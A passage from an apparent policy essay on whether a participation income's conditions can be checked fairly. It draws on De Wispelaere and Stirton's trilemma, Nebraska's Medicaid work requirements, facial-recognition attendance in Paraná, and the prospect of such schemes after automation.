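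The managers' supervisor told Cookson that managers should not be able to act as "judge and jury". Taking the decision away from them would stop the favours for corn, but Sunilda would also have lost her payment unless she could appeal to somebody else who could check her story with the nurse.

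## Can a broad list of approved activities be checked fairly?

CCT programmes mostly pay for things that children do in schools and clinics, where somebody keeps a record. A nurse could have confirmed Sunilda's story, and a Brazilian family can ask to see the school register. Atkinson's participation income would also pay adults for looking after relatives and helping in their neighbourhoods, often with no official or professional present. De Wispelaere and Stirton argue that a government could not write, check and enforce such a broad condition without giving up something the scheme's supporters want.

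### Three ways to write the rule

They judge a rule by three qualities, which they take from the legal scholar Colin Diver. A rule is transparent if people agree on what its words mean, accessible if officials can easily apply it to a particular person, and congruent if following it leads to the result the policy intends. They then draft the participation condition in three ways, and each draft lacks one of these qualities:

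| Draft | Who would qualify | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Short list | Anyone who spends at least 10 hours a week in a job, in self-employment, volunteering for a charity, studying at a university or college, or caring for a dependent parent, child or spouse | Congruence |
| General standard | Anyone substantially engaged in a suitable activity that society values | Accessibility |
| Long table | Anyone who does something in a detailed official table of jobs, voluntary posts, courses, disabilities and kinds of care | Transparency |

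The short list is clear and easy to apply, but it fits the policy's aim poorly. A man who looks after an elderly neighbour would get nothing, because the neighbour is not his parent, child or spouse. Someone who enrolled on a worthless course would get the full payment. De Wispelaere and Stirton call this creative compliance, meaning that people meet the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. They expect people to set up charities just to qualify.

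Under the general standard, an official could pay the helpful neighbour and refuse the sham student. But this works only if officials agree on what society values, which is unlikely in a modern society. One caseworker might accept coaching a chess club or singing in a church choir, while another might refuse both. A claimant who lost the payment would have no definite criterion to cite in challenging the decision, much like a Hungarian family whose inspector disliked the look of its yard.

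The long table settles most such cases in advance, provided that its writers have thought of every useful thing a person might do. It would be too long for most claimants to know, so they would have to rely on what a caseworker told them, as the mothers in Cajamarca did. De Wispelaere and Stirton summarise research on welfare offices, which found that overworked caseworkers fell back on rules of thumb, favoured easy cases and gave important information to only some clients. Adding rules did not help, because caseworkers ignored the cumbersome ones and used their remaining freedom to cut the number of claimants, which they took to be the real goal.

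### Checking care at home

However well the rule is written, officials would have to find out who meets it. Payroll records show who has a job and colleges know who has enrolled, but no office has a reliable list of who cares for whom at home, or for how many hours. To check that, the government would have to inspect people's homes or take their word for it.

Officials can check part of a claim for Britain's Carer's Allowance, which pays people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after a disabled person. Their own records show whether the disabled person receives a disability benefit, which establishes that somebody needs care, but they rely on the carer's statement for the hours.

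A broad list would also require records from more organisations, including tax offices, colleges, charities and social services. Somebody would have to decide what happens when those records are missing or conflict. Officials could assume that people qualify unless there is evidence against them, or require them to prove that they do. The choice matters most for carers and informal volunteers, who have the least paperwork.

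De Wispelaere and Stirton conclude that a participation income faces a trilemma. Its supporters want it to cover many activities, to require real participation, and to be cheap and unintrusive to run, but a government can have only two of these at once. It therefore has three options:

- **Strict enforcement of a broad list.** This takes a large staff, home inspections and harsh penalties. Supporters of UBI would object to the intrusion, and supporters of tougher welfare rules would object to the cost.
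- **A narrow list.** The government accepts only activities that already leave good records, mainly jobs and formal training. The scheme then becomes a form of workfare, in which benefits depend on working or preparing for work, and it leaves out the care and volunteering that made the idea attractive.
- **A broad list with weak checks.** Almost everyone gets the money, so the scheme is nearly a UBI. Atkinson might have accepted that, but Stuart White and others who think recipients owe something in return would not.

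A government could run a scheme on any of these terms, but people who campaigned together for a participation income would want different ones, and their political alliance could break up once officials had to choose. The philosopher Brian Barry guessed that governments would eventually move towards a UBI because checking is expensive and intrusive. De Wispelaere and Stirton think governments might just as easily respond to complaints about fraud by tightening the criteria until the scheme became workfare.

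McGann and Murphy, in *Income Support in an Eco-Social State*, prefer a participation income to a UBI partly because a UBI gives no more to people who provide care than to people who do not. But they acknowledge that deciding who is eligible remains difficult. A book chapter, *Criticisms of participation income* (2022), finds the administrative objections stronger than the philosophical ones.

### Wrong decisions in a scheme that covers almost everyone

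Atkinson's list is so broad that it would exclude few people. According to a note by the Citizen's Income Trust, Malcolm Torry, a British advocate of unconditional income, calculated that it would exclude only 1.2 per cent of the UK population, or roughly 800,000 people, at considerable administrative cost. To find them, the government would have to check tens of millions of others, and some of the checks would go wrong.

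Suppose a scheme covers 200 million adults, roughly the number of Americans aged 18 to 64. Of these, 95 per cent do what the scheme requires, and officials check everyone every month. If each compliant person has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly failing, 3.8 million people lose a month's income that they have earned. If the errors are independent from month to month, the chance of getting through a year without one is 0.98 multiplied by itself 12 times, or 78.5 per cent. The other 21.5 per cent, about 41 million people, lose at least one payment. The table gives the results for other error rates:

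| Chance of wrongly failing a compliant person at each check | Compliant people cut off each month | Compliant person's chance of at least one wrong cut-off in a year | Compliant people as a share of everyone cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 190,000 | 1.2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 950,000 | 5.8 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 3.8 million | 21.5 per cent | 28 per cent |
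| 5 per cent | 9.5 million | 46.0 per cent | 49 per cent |

The last column assumes that officials catch all 10 million people who really fail the condition. If only 1.2 per cent failed it, as in Torry's estimate, then with a 2 per cent error rate, 62 per cent of the people cut off would have met the condition. A wider list means fewer people really fail, so mistakes make up a larger share of recorded failures.

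Errors in real programmes are unlikely to be independent. A carer with no payslip, or a casual worker whose hours change every week, will have the same problem each month. If the errors always fell on the same people, the 2 per cent error rate would harm 3.8 million people instead of 41 million, but each would lose a whole year's income.

A government can fail fewer people unfairly by checking less often or by looking back over a longer period. At a 2 per cent error rate, one check a year wrongly fails 2 per cent of compliant people, and two checks wrongly fail about 4 per cent. A woman with irregular shifts who has an even chance of working enough hours in any given month would fail half of all monthly checks. If she needed only one month with enough hours in the past six, she would fail about 1.6 per cent of the time.

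### Nebraska's test of work, study and volunteering

The United States has begun to test a fairly broad list on a large scale, although the benefit is health insurance rather than cash. Medicaid is the public insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, and some states have chosen to extend it to additional adults. A 2025 federal law requires those adults to work or volunteer for 80 hours a month, or be in school at least half-time, according to PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026). Most states were due to start on 1 January 2027, but Nebraska began on 1 May 2026.

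Nebraska's list resembles the short list above with a long table of exceptions. The activities are work, school or an apprenticeship, work programmes, and community service or volunteering, and people can combine them to reach 80 hours (Nebraska DHHS's *MAC Meeting Slides* (2026)). The law treats care as an exemption, not an activity. Caregivers, parents of young children and people with disabilities or serious illnesses do not have to report any hours (Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026)). Nebraska DHHS's *Work Requirements* lists other exempt groups, including people in drug treatment and people who left jail within the past 90 days. People who have been in hospital can submit a declaration of temporary hardship.

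An exemption spares a mother from logging her hours only if somebody knows that she has one. Families USA, which campaigns for wider health coverage, says in *Nebraska's Rushed Implementation of Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* that the state described important exemptions incompletely and said little about how applicants could claim them. This is the lack of transparency that De Wispelaere and Stirton expect from a long table.

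Nebraska starts with its own records. Its Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, said that income and health-care data could settle 74 per cent of cases automatically, according to Becker's' *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*. A monthly income of 580 dollars meets the requirement because it equals 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of 7.25 dollars. Because income stands in for hours, somebody paid 29 dollars an hour qualifies after 20 hours, but volunteers have no equivalent record.

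Existing members are checked when their coverage comes up for renewal. They need one month of qualifying activity or exemption since their last renewal, a period that is usually a year in 2026 and will be six months from 2027 (Nebraska Appleseed's *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements*). This is much easier to meet than a check every month.

### Who lost coverage, and why

Nebraska's health department calls the start of its Medicaid work rules "very successful". It says 86 per cent of affected applicants met the requirement or qualified for an exclusion, and 93 per cent of existing members kept their coverage, according to NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). About 70,000 adults are subject to the rules. If 7 per cent of them lost coverage at renewal, that would be 4,900 people.

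The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group, had estimated that between 28,000 and 41,000 Nebraskans were at risk of losing Medicaid coverage. Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday* explains that this range counts everyone who would need to do something to stay enrolled. Elizabeth Zhang, a researcher at the group, said fewer would lose coverage if the state could identify most of those who meet the requirements on its own. So far the state seems to have done so, which supports the department's objection that the estimates assumed too much paperwork.

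The reasons for the losses are less reassuring. Georgetown CCF's *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026), by a university policy centre critical of the rule, reports that at least 1,090 people lost coverage or failed to get it in the first months. About 92 per cent of existing members who lost coverage, and 84 per cent of rejected applicants, had not supplied the information the state asked for. Another 4,434 applicants failed to enrol for "any other reason", which the state had not explained. Some of them may have earned too much, but others may have given up on the paperwork.

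Georgetown CCF concludes that red tape is excluding people who work or should be exempt. Galewitz (2026), in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*, also attributes the loss of coverage to paperwork. The data do not quite prove that the people who lost coverage were compliant. Someone who knows she does not meet the condition has little reason to return the form, and the state records her the same way as a full-time carer who never opened the letter.

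The wrongful failure rate could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to more than 6 per cent, depending on how many of the people who sent no information were compliant. If seven members in 100 lost coverage and 92 per cent of those had sent no information, about 6.4 in every 100 failed for that reason. If all of them were compliant, the state wrongly failed more than 6 per cent of compliant people in a single round of checks, three times the rate in the example of 200 million adults. The state could narrow the range by tracing a sample of those who did not reply.

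Earlier evidence suggests that people often fail to meet conditions because of paperwork. In Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main American cash programme for poor families, most sanctions were for missing an appointment or filling in a form badly, according to research that De Wispelaere and Stirton cite. Some families lost their whole grant as a result.

Eli McCreary of Omaha was 64 and had just been diagnosed with kidney cancer when a hospital told him that he no longer had Medicaid. He also had diabetes and a chronic lung disease. He told NPR that a call-centre worker said he had not met his work requirement. The exemption for serious illness appears to fit him. He cancelled a scan and other tests, and he missed a doctor who visits Omaha only occasionally, which caused a month's delay that restoring his coverage later would not undo.

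Some people may be put off applying at all, and they do not appear in any count of refusals. *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* (Grabenstein, 2026) reports that the Health Center Association of Nebraska usually helps about 15 people a month to enrol in Medicaid, but enrolled nobody in May 2026, the first month of the state's work requirement. That fall is unlikely to be chance, though slow processing could explain part of it.

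In Nebraska, a broad list worked largely as a check on wages with a set of exemptions. Of the 2,449 people who kept their coverage because they met the activity requirement, 97 per cent qualified through their income. At most about 70 qualified in another way, such as study or community service. Among everyone who kept coverage, 61 per cent were exempt, mainly as parents or because of poor health. Perhaps few people in Nebraska volunteer for 80 hours a month, or perhaps some do but could not easily prove it.

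### What the checks cost and what they achieve

Nebraska budgeted 8.2 million dollars for contractors over two years, according to NPR, or about 59 dollars a year for each of the 70,000 adults. The budget also covers other Medicaid changes, including more frequent eligibility checks, but excludes the state's own employees. Spending 59 dollars a year per person is small compared with the cost of insuring an adult, but it would be much harder to justify for a payment as small as Morocco's.

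The budget also leaves out the part of the administrative work that strict enforcement shifts onto claimants, who have to spend time proving their compliance. In Peru that could mean a three-hour walk to a clinic, and in Nebraska it means finding out which documents the state wants and sending them.

Supporters of the American requirement say it will help people out of poverty and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years. Opponents cite research that found no increase in employment under earlier work requirements (Michigan Public, 2026). Many of the people who lost coverage under those rules had not heard of them or could not deal with the paperwork. Arkansas tried a Medicaid work requirement in 2018, and Georgia introduced one in 2023. Nebraska's first figures count only coverage, so they cannot show whether the rule led anyone to take a job.

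Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects the rules to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. Estimates of how many will lose Medicaid by 2028 range from 3 million to 8.6 million. Other states may find the checks harder than Nebraska did. KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* reports that, before the rule took effect, the state's renewal system matched or beat the national average on several measures, and 88 per cent of the people who kept their coverage did so without sending in a form.

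American officials also face the trilemma. A survey found that 29 of the 43 states subject to Medicaid's work requirement planned to let people declare their own compliance, nine were considering it and five did not want to. The federal agency in charge wants states to verify these declarations. Georgetown CCF's *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) argues that forcing states to do so would be illegal. If states accept declarations without checking, coverage becomes closer to unconditional. If they verify everything, more people who meet the requirement will fail the check because they lack a document.

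Montana introduced its Medicaid work requirement on 1 July 2026 with a soft launch, in which a state runs the system for a while before anyone loses coverage. State officials told lawmakers in September that it was going well (Bolton 2026, *State health officials say Medicaid work requirement rollout is going well*). Two weeks later, Bolton (2026, *Confusion and Angst Follow State's Early Rollout of Medicaid Work Rules*) reported that the rules were causing uncertainty and anxiety. In November the federal government allowed states to wait until July 2027 before removing anyone from coverage, and states have until 11 December to decide whether to do so. NPR reports that Democrats, who will control Congress from January, plan to repeal the requirement, though President Trump could veto it.

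### A shorter list for young people in Britain

Britain may choose a narrow list of approved activities. In 2026 the government backed a review by Alan Milburn, a former health secretary, which defines participation as employment, education and training. The review, *From a Welfare State to a Working State*, proposes a Youth Allowance for young people who accept certain obligations. Lee Seng Kiat (2026), a member of BIEN's executive committee who opposes the plan, describes it in *A Working State Needs a Basic Income*. The allowance would be a means-tested income floor, and recipients could do some part-time work before it started to shrink.

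All three leave records with employers, colleges or training providers, so officials could check them fairly cheaply. Lee objects that parenting, care and housework would not count, although some of the most valuable work in society is unpaid. De Wispelaere and Stirton predict this problem for a narrow list. A 20-year-old who looks after a disabled mother full-time would depend on getting an exemption.

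Besides conditions, Milburn's plan includes a new youth service and guarantees of opportunities and support, whereas a participation income on its own provides only money. Lee fears that the new services will absorb funds that could have gone directly to young people. Lee also argues that people's survival should not depend on taking part in government-chosen activities when entry-level jobs may be disappearing. The review proposes an observatory to track the effect of AI on young people's work. If jobs became scarce, meeting the condition would depend increasingly on how many education and training places the government was willing to fund.

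### Letting claimants help to write the conditions

Laruffa, McGann and Murphy, in *Enabling Participation Income for an Eco-Social State*, reply directly to De Wispelaere and Stirton. They propose that citizens help decide what counts as participation, and that officials encourage people by offering them worthwhile options instead of threatening sanctions. This would address two kinds of arbitrariness identified by the political theorist Cristian Pérez-Muñoz: the criteria may disadvantage the people who most depend on the payment, and they may be written through a process that outsiders can't follow.

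The main example comes from the Netherlands. A 2015 law required people on social assistance to take part in society but let each municipality decide what this meant. Many municipalities monitored claimants closely and imposed sanctions, with little success. Several then ran "trust experiments", in which advisers stopped watching claimants closely and drew up plans based on what each person thought worth doing, including education and volunteering. An evaluation found that participants' well-being, perceived health and confidence in their own abilities improved more than those of a reference group. Their employment results were also better.

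In Scotland, five council areas worked with charities to offer lone parents voluntary employment support that the parents helped to plan. Thirty per cent found paid work, and between 36 and 39 per cent reported better confidence, self-esteem or health. Laruffa and colleagues give no figures for similar parents outside the programme, and parents who volunteer for help finding a job may be more likely to find one anyway. In Denmark, six municipalities gave staff and claimants more freedom to negotiate what each person should do.

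The Dutch results are the most useful because they suggest that people on benefits kept taking part when officials stopped checking. Similarly, Morocco's labelled transfer raised schooling without an attendance rule. A scheme based on trust also makes wrong records far less harmful. If an adviser misunderstands what a carer does all day, the carer keeps her income while they talk about it again.

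The proposal by Laruffa and colleagues still faces the trilemma. It gives up sanctions and accepts weak checks, so a person who did nothing could keep collecting the money. Those who want recipients to give something in return would have to accept that most people will do so unasked. The Dutch claimants still had to pass a means test, and the proposal would keep one, though it would assess each person's own income and set the limit well above the poverty line. This replaces a difficult check on behaviour with an easier check on income, but Atkinson had hoped to avoid means tests.

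The approach also needs a range of activities for people to choose from. In all three countries, local governments already worked closely with charities, training providers and other services, and Laruffa and colleagues accept that the approach may not transfer easily to places without such partnerships. They also note that the existing schemes still focused mostly on getting people into jobs, so these schemes provide little evidence on how well claimants and officials would agree about care or voluntary work.

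## Which findings carry over to a world where few people earn wages?

The Dutch claimants whose advisers stopped monitoring them could still look for a job, as could most adults in the programmes described so far. Progresa topped up what Mexican parents earned from farming or day labour. A scheme for a world after automation would pay people with few other sources of income, possibly for life. No government has tried this. The CCT evidence can still help, because each finding has a cause that may grow stronger or weaker as wages disappear.

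Economists disagree about how close such a world is. Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, argues that AI is unlikely to replace most jobs in the medium run because machines cannot yet do in-person physical work cheaply enough. On this view, many office workers would move into physical jobs, often at lower pay and after a long spell without work, well before most people stopped earning wages.

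The table assesses each finding separately. High confidence means that several programmes and ordinary economic reasoning support the same conclusion. Low confidence means that nobody has studied a similar situation.

| Finding from CCTs | If few people earn wages | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do more of what earns a payment | Stronger | High | Refusing would cost people nearly all their income, and jobs would no longer compete for their time |
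| The paid proxy can rise without the goal | Stronger | Medium | Purpose and character are harder to measure than learning or earnings |
| People game the records | Stronger | Medium | A false record would be worth more, though better checks would catch some |
| Payment can weaken people's own reasons | Unknown | Low | Nobody has studied a payment this large, or one that never ends |
| Officials use their discretion for and against recipients | Stronger | High | Recipients could not afford to refuse an extra demand |
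| Some people who comply lose money | Each mistake does far more harm, but mistakes may be more or less common | High for the harm, low for how often | Families would have no wages to fall back on, and automated checks could improve the records or spoil them |

### From a tenth of a family's income to nearly all of it

CCT payments have ranged from about 5 per cent of a household's spending in Morocco to 40 per cent of a large poor family's income in Brazil. Ecuador's transfer added about 10 per cent to an eligible family's spending, according to *Does Money Matter?*. *Cash Transfer Size* (2024), an Innovations for Poverty Action brief, divides low-value from high-value transfers at 20 per cent of average yearly income or spending. A scheme that replaced wages might supply 90 per cent of a person's income, so any forecast of how people would respond to it goes far beyond the range of the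 evidence.

Compliance would almost certainly rise. In the earlier example of a family choosing between school and work, the payment had to make up for the 100 pesos the child could earn. If nobody will hire the child, that sum falls to almost nothing, and many families would choose school without any payment. An adult who took a course would give up free time instead of a wage, and few people would value that time more than a payment that made up nearly all their income.

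A government could change what people do without putting so much at risk. *Cash Transfer Size* reports that small, frequent payments can change behaviour if they arrive reliably and with a suitable message. In Malawi, a conditional payment of 5 dollars a month worked as well as one of 10 dollars. Making a payment large would therefore do little more to persuade people, but it would add a great deal to what they lost if they failed to meet the condition.

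Economists often assume that a loss hurts according to the proportion of income it removes, so that losing half of one's income is equally bad for rich and poor. The harm is then the natural logarithm of income before the loss divided by income after it. The next table applies this rule and sets the harm of losing an Ecuador-sized payment at 1:

| Payment as a share of total income | Left out of every 100 after a cut-off | Harm of losing the payment |
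|---|---|---|
| 9 per cent (Ecuador, and roughly Malawi) | 91 | 1 |
| 23 per cent (Progresa) | 77 | 2.8 |
| 40 per cent (Brazilian family with three schoolchildren) | 60 | 5.4 |
| 90 per cent (a scheme that replaces wages) | 10 | 24 |

The rule probably understates the last figure, because a person left with a tenth of their income may not be able to afford food or rent.

A condition that threatens most of a person's income could be about as hard to justify as Malawi's, even if far more people complied. In Malawi, the condition changed what 8 girls in 100 did and 31 failed it, so the schooling had to be worth almost four times as much as the lost money to each girl who changed. If the threat of losing 90 per cent of their income persuades all but 5 people in 100 to comply, and 61 would have complied anyway, as in Malawi, the condition changes what 34 people do. Each of the 5 who fail suffers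 a loss 24 times as bad as in Malawi, so the change has to be worth 5 × 24 / 34, or about 3.5 Malawi-sized losses, to each person who makes it.

The total looks no worse, but five people now bear all the harm, and each faces destitution. They would also differ from the Malawian girls who left school, many of whom married. Anyone who could comply would have done so, which leaves people too ill or confused to manage it and people whose records are wrong.

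People could also no longer give up the grant to avoid its conditions. Women in the Mexican village that Dygert studied could do so and live on their other earnings if they found the clinic's extra tasks unbearable. If people had no other earnings, an official who invented a condition could expect everyone to meet it.

### When the goal is a sense of purpose

Progresa's planners wanted children to earn more as adults, and researchers could eventually check whether they did. If few people earn wages, that reason for schooling weakens, and so does the best long-run measure of whether the paid behaviour did any good. The proposals for income after automation mostly aim instead to give people a worthwhile way to spend their time.

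There is a real problem for such payments to solve. Marinescu argues that governments can replace the income from lost jobs fairly easily, particularly if AI makes the economy much more productive, but that the happiness and meaning people get from work will be harder to replace. Studies of laid-off workers find that losing a job raises the risk of death. Marinescu also cites the philosopher John Danaher, who warns that people may lose their sense of achievement when their actions no longer affect the world, and may lose the chance to contribute something of value to others.

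Money alone may not be enough to sustain well-being. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, describes an American trial that gave about 1,000 people on low incomes 1,000 dollars a month for three years with no conditions. Some of the gains in well-being shrank after the first year. Recipients worked only 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the control group, so most still had jobs, and the trial cannot show how people would fare with money but no work.

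Marinescu worries that life without work could go badly if nothing encourages people to do what matters to them, as wages encourage them to work. This is the best case for paying people to do worthwhile things. But Marinescu also argues that the particular activity hardly matters. The example is Hirayama, who cleans public toilets in Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days* and has a good life because he takes pride in the work, enjoys small things and helps people who do not thank him. Another man could clean the same toilets for the same hours and find it pointless. An institution can approve toilet cleaning and record the hours, but it can't record the cleaner's attitude.

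Crowding out, in which payment weakens people's own reasons for doing something, would matter more in a world where few people earn wages than it does for vaccination, which works whatever the mother's motive. If people are paid to visit neighbours so that they will find the visits meaningful, a payment that turns the visits into a chore defeats its purpose, even if people visit more often. The studies in Malawi and Cambodia found no sign that payment had weakened children's own reasons for schooling, but they are poor guides to this question because they counted years in school and the payments ended after two or three years.

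Age also matters because CCTs mostly concern children, who outgrow them, and society already accepts that somebody else decides whether a ten-year-old goes to school. Under the new proposals, a 50-year-old would have to satisfy an institution's idea of self-improvement, with no end date for the supervision.

### Calling the roll by camera

Many of the failures described above, from Peru to Nebraska, came from poor or missing records. If AI made checking cheap and accurate, a government could perhaps enforce many conditions without these mistakes.

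Schools in the southern Brazilian state of Paraná have been trying facial recognition for taking attendance since 2023. The teacher photographs the class with a phone, and software on a remote server compares each face with a database of pupils. The app marks the pupils it recognises as present and the others as absent (Schmidt and Coelho, *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad*, 2026). The state brought the system into more than 1,700 schools with about a million pupils. Such systems are still uncommon elsewhere in Brazil. A national survey, Cetic.br's *Escolas, por uso de sistema de identificação dos alunos por reconhecimento facial* (2026), found that 9 per cent of state-run schools identified pupils by their faces.

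Crepaldi, Morgado and Spolon, of São Paulo State University, found that the roll-call system was 91.1 per cent accurate on average, below the 95 per cent the state's contract required. They ran 20 trials in high-school classes at one school in June 2023, so the accuracy across the whole state could be quite different. The system did shorten the roll call, but it still took about two minutes, and the state had promised 30 seconds.

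An error rate of 9 per cent matters because Bolsa Família now requires pupils older than six to attend at least three-quarters of their classes. Suppose the camera misses 8.9 per cent of the pupils who are present, never marks an absent pupil present, and nobody corrects the result. A girl who attends 80 per cent of her classes then has a recorded attendance of 0.911 × 80, or 72.9 per cent, and does not meet the requirement. She would have to attend 82.3 per cent of classes to meet it. The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly among pupils. If the software fails to recognise one boy three times in ten, his recorded attendance is only 70 per cent even if he attends every class.

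Teachers can correct the register, and Paraná's education department says that teachers check the list, that using the system is optional and that a technical failure does not automatically count as an absence. Schmidt and Coelho found no confirmed case of a family losing Bolsa Família because of a false absence, but they did find errors that nobody had corrected at first. One pupil who had been in class saw in her app that she was marked absent. When a school counsellor raised it, the teacher, who no longer felt responsible for the record, replied that he had used the camera and it had shown everything was fine.

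In August 2026 Brazil's data protection agency, ANPD, stopped the experiment by ordering Paraná to suspend facial recognition for attendance until the agency decides otherwise (*Despacho Decisório 2*, 2026). The technical analysis behind the order (ANPD, 2026) describes a problem that better software would reduce but may not remove. Errors become routine if nobody checks the computer's matches, but a teacher who checks them all does the job twice and could simply have called the names and ticked them off on a screen. Children make this harder because their faces change enough every four to six months to disturb the measurements the software uses. The agency found no evidence that anybody had independently tested the system's accuracy on children.

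Adults' faces are more stable, but a scheme for adults would have to cover the old and the ill. Jornal de Brasília's *Idosos enfrentam taxa de erro cinco vezes maior em biometria facial* (2026) reports that facial checks fail five times as often for older people. One woman, Eunice, has a muscle disease that has altered her face. Someone like her would have the same trouble at every check, which is the worst case for a payment that requires passing them all.

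### Which problems would better AI solve?

Paraná signed its contract in 2022, and AI has improved a lot since then. Current systems can read a badly scanned medical file or interview a claimant by phone in her own language. Such a system could have told Eli McCreary, the Nebraskan with kidney cancer, that his illness might exempt him. Software that found a missing document itself, or asked for it again in plain words, could prevent many of Nebraska's coverage losses. It would also cost much less than a caseworker. So the administrative cost of a broad list, which De Wispelaere and Stirton considered almost prohibitive, may no longer be a serious objection.

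Cheap checks should also stop some false records, because a teacher cannot easily mark a child present if a camera would show an empty chair, but people find ways around them. India's rural employment guarantee pays adults for manual work on public projects, and the Ministry of Rural Development requires two time-stamped, location-tagged photographs a day of the workers at nearly every site. The Wire's *Two Photos or No Pay* reports that the ministry later found problems including photographs of other photographs, irrelevant pictures and attendance figures that did not match the image. In July 2025 the ministry told states to set up units to check the photographs by hand every day, using existing staff, according to Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital first attendance system for MGNREGS workers*.

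Better software would catch a photograph of a photograph, but the people being checked could also use better software to fake a month of convincing pictures or a carer's diary. AI makes checking cheaper, but it may also make false records easier to produce, and people would have more reason to produce them because the payment would be most of their income. It is hard to say which side would gain more, so the prediction about gaming has only medium confidence in the table.

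Some attendance records are falsified after attendance is checked. Élio da Silva, a teacher in Paraná, told Schmidt and Coelho that internal instructions had led schools to list certain pupils as having no attendance when they had been in class. A seventh-grader with three absences disappeared from the official attendance records until after the federal government had compiled its data. Whatever the motive, an accurate camera would not have prevented this.

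### Who sets the rules, and who hears the appeal

Accurate checks would establish what a person did, but somebody would still have to decide whether it deserved payment. Caseworkers who disagree about whether coaching a chess club counts would disagree just as much if they had a perfect record of the coaching.

Cheap monitoring also makes it easy to add conditions, because cameras that are already in place can be used to enforce another one at almost no extra cost. In Peru, a manager who wanted mothers to keep a vegetable garden had to walk to the village to check. Paraná's education department told the regulator, ANPD, that its attendance system could also help to recognise intruders, dangerous objects and risky behaviour. ANPD objected that parents had been told about an entirely different purpose.

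Politicians can also decide when to check, even when new technology is available. Brazil's federal government had planned to review 3.3 million records in Bolsa Família and a benefit for poor elderly and disabled people. In August 2026, two months before a national election, it extended the deadline for a biometric requirement to December and said no family would be cut off for lack of a home visit before July 2027 (Machado da Costa 2026, *Pente-fino de Bolsa Família e BPC fica para depois das eleições*). A shortage of staff for home visits may explain part of the delay. The delay also fits what Brollo and colleagues found about mayors, and it protected recipients from hasty mistakes.

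Automated checks did serious harm in Australia and the Netherlands because the rule behind them was wrong or the penalty was too harsh. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government compared benefit records with annual income from the tax office, spreading each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, lose her job, and truthfully declare no earnings while she claimed benefit for the other half. Her average would be 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the system would treat her as having hidden 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of unemployment. Officials sent people like her a debt notice and left them to prove it wrong, often with payslips from years before. The government eventually conceded that the method was unlawful and repaid the money.

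The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. A risk-scoring program that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk helped choose whom to investigate. Officials then often demanded the whole benefit back over small paperwork errors, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Even with accurate data, the results in both countries would have been unjust. Software let officials apply a bad assumption, or suspicion of a particular group, to far more people than they could have reached by hand, and appeals did not stop them for years.

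As a safeguard, Brazilian legislators have proposed a bill that would ban any automatic link between algorithmically generated attendance records and decisions about benefits (Ramiro 2026, *Brazil's Data Protection Agency Faces Landmark Test on Kids and Facial Recognition*). It would also invalidate any facial-recognition record that cannot be reviewed. A person would again decide whether a record leads to a sanction, which would bring back some of the cost and discretion that automation had removed.

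Privacy is the remaining problem, and better technology could make it worse. Paraná kept pupils' face data for as long as they were enrolled, which ANPD calculates could mean 14 years per child. Queiroz (2026), in *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar*, reports that investigators found five irregularities, including obstruction of their inquiry. The state is also privatising the technology company that ran the system, so the government may have even less control over the data it collected.

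InternetLab's *Educação na mira* (2023) found that some Brazilian municipalities passed the data of frequently absent pupils to child-protection councils. That may help a neglected child, but a faulty camera can also lead an official to visit the family.

School attendance is at least semi-public, but to verify that a man spends 35 hours a week looking after his mother, a computer would have to watch or listen in her home while he washed and fed her. AI would not free a participation income from the trilemma De Wispelaere and Stirton described, because it could make strict checks cheap only through more intrusion than any human inspector would attempt.

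Regulators have already doubted whether people's consent to this kind of monitoring means much. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined a school board that had tested facial recognition on 22 pupils for three weeks. It held that the pupils could not freely consent because the school had so much power over them. A French court halted two similar projects the next year, partly for the same reason. The argument is stronger for an institution that provides nearly all of a person's income.

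### Depending on a single payer

A more pessimistic argument is that automation weakens governments' reasons to pay at all. After the Industrial Revolution, healthy, literate workers made states richer and stronger. Those workers lived close together in cities and could strike, which gave them a way to demand the vote and decent treatment. CCTs draw on the same bargain, since a government that pays for a child's schooling can expect a more productive adult. If machines do the work, people without jobs can't put pressure on the government by striking, and spending on citizens takes money away from the machines that keep the country competitive.

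If a government no longer needed skilled workers, the main check on which behaviours it rewards would weaken. A government that needs skilled workers has its own reasons to reward real learning, but without that need it might come to prefer conditions that keep people occupied and quiet. This could happen without bad intentions, because officials who needed nothing from recipients except an absence of trouble would tend to notice trouble and reward people for avoiding it. Chinese officials have similarly used the *dibao* to keep watch on people they consider a threat.

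Trammell and Ho set out this worry about dependence but think it may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, such as the old, the disabled and the destitute. They see no law of nature that would stop this from continuing. If a rich citizen refuses to pay tax today, courts funded by other taxpayers make him pay, and this arrangement could survive automation.

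This reply is even stronger in a democracy. CCT recipients are a minority even in Brazil, yet the president's allies there lost votes when families received warnings shortly before an election. If most adults lived on the payment, a party that enforced the conditions harshly would risk offending most of the electorate. Citizens could vote to shorten or abolish the list of conditions, even if no one wanted to hire them.

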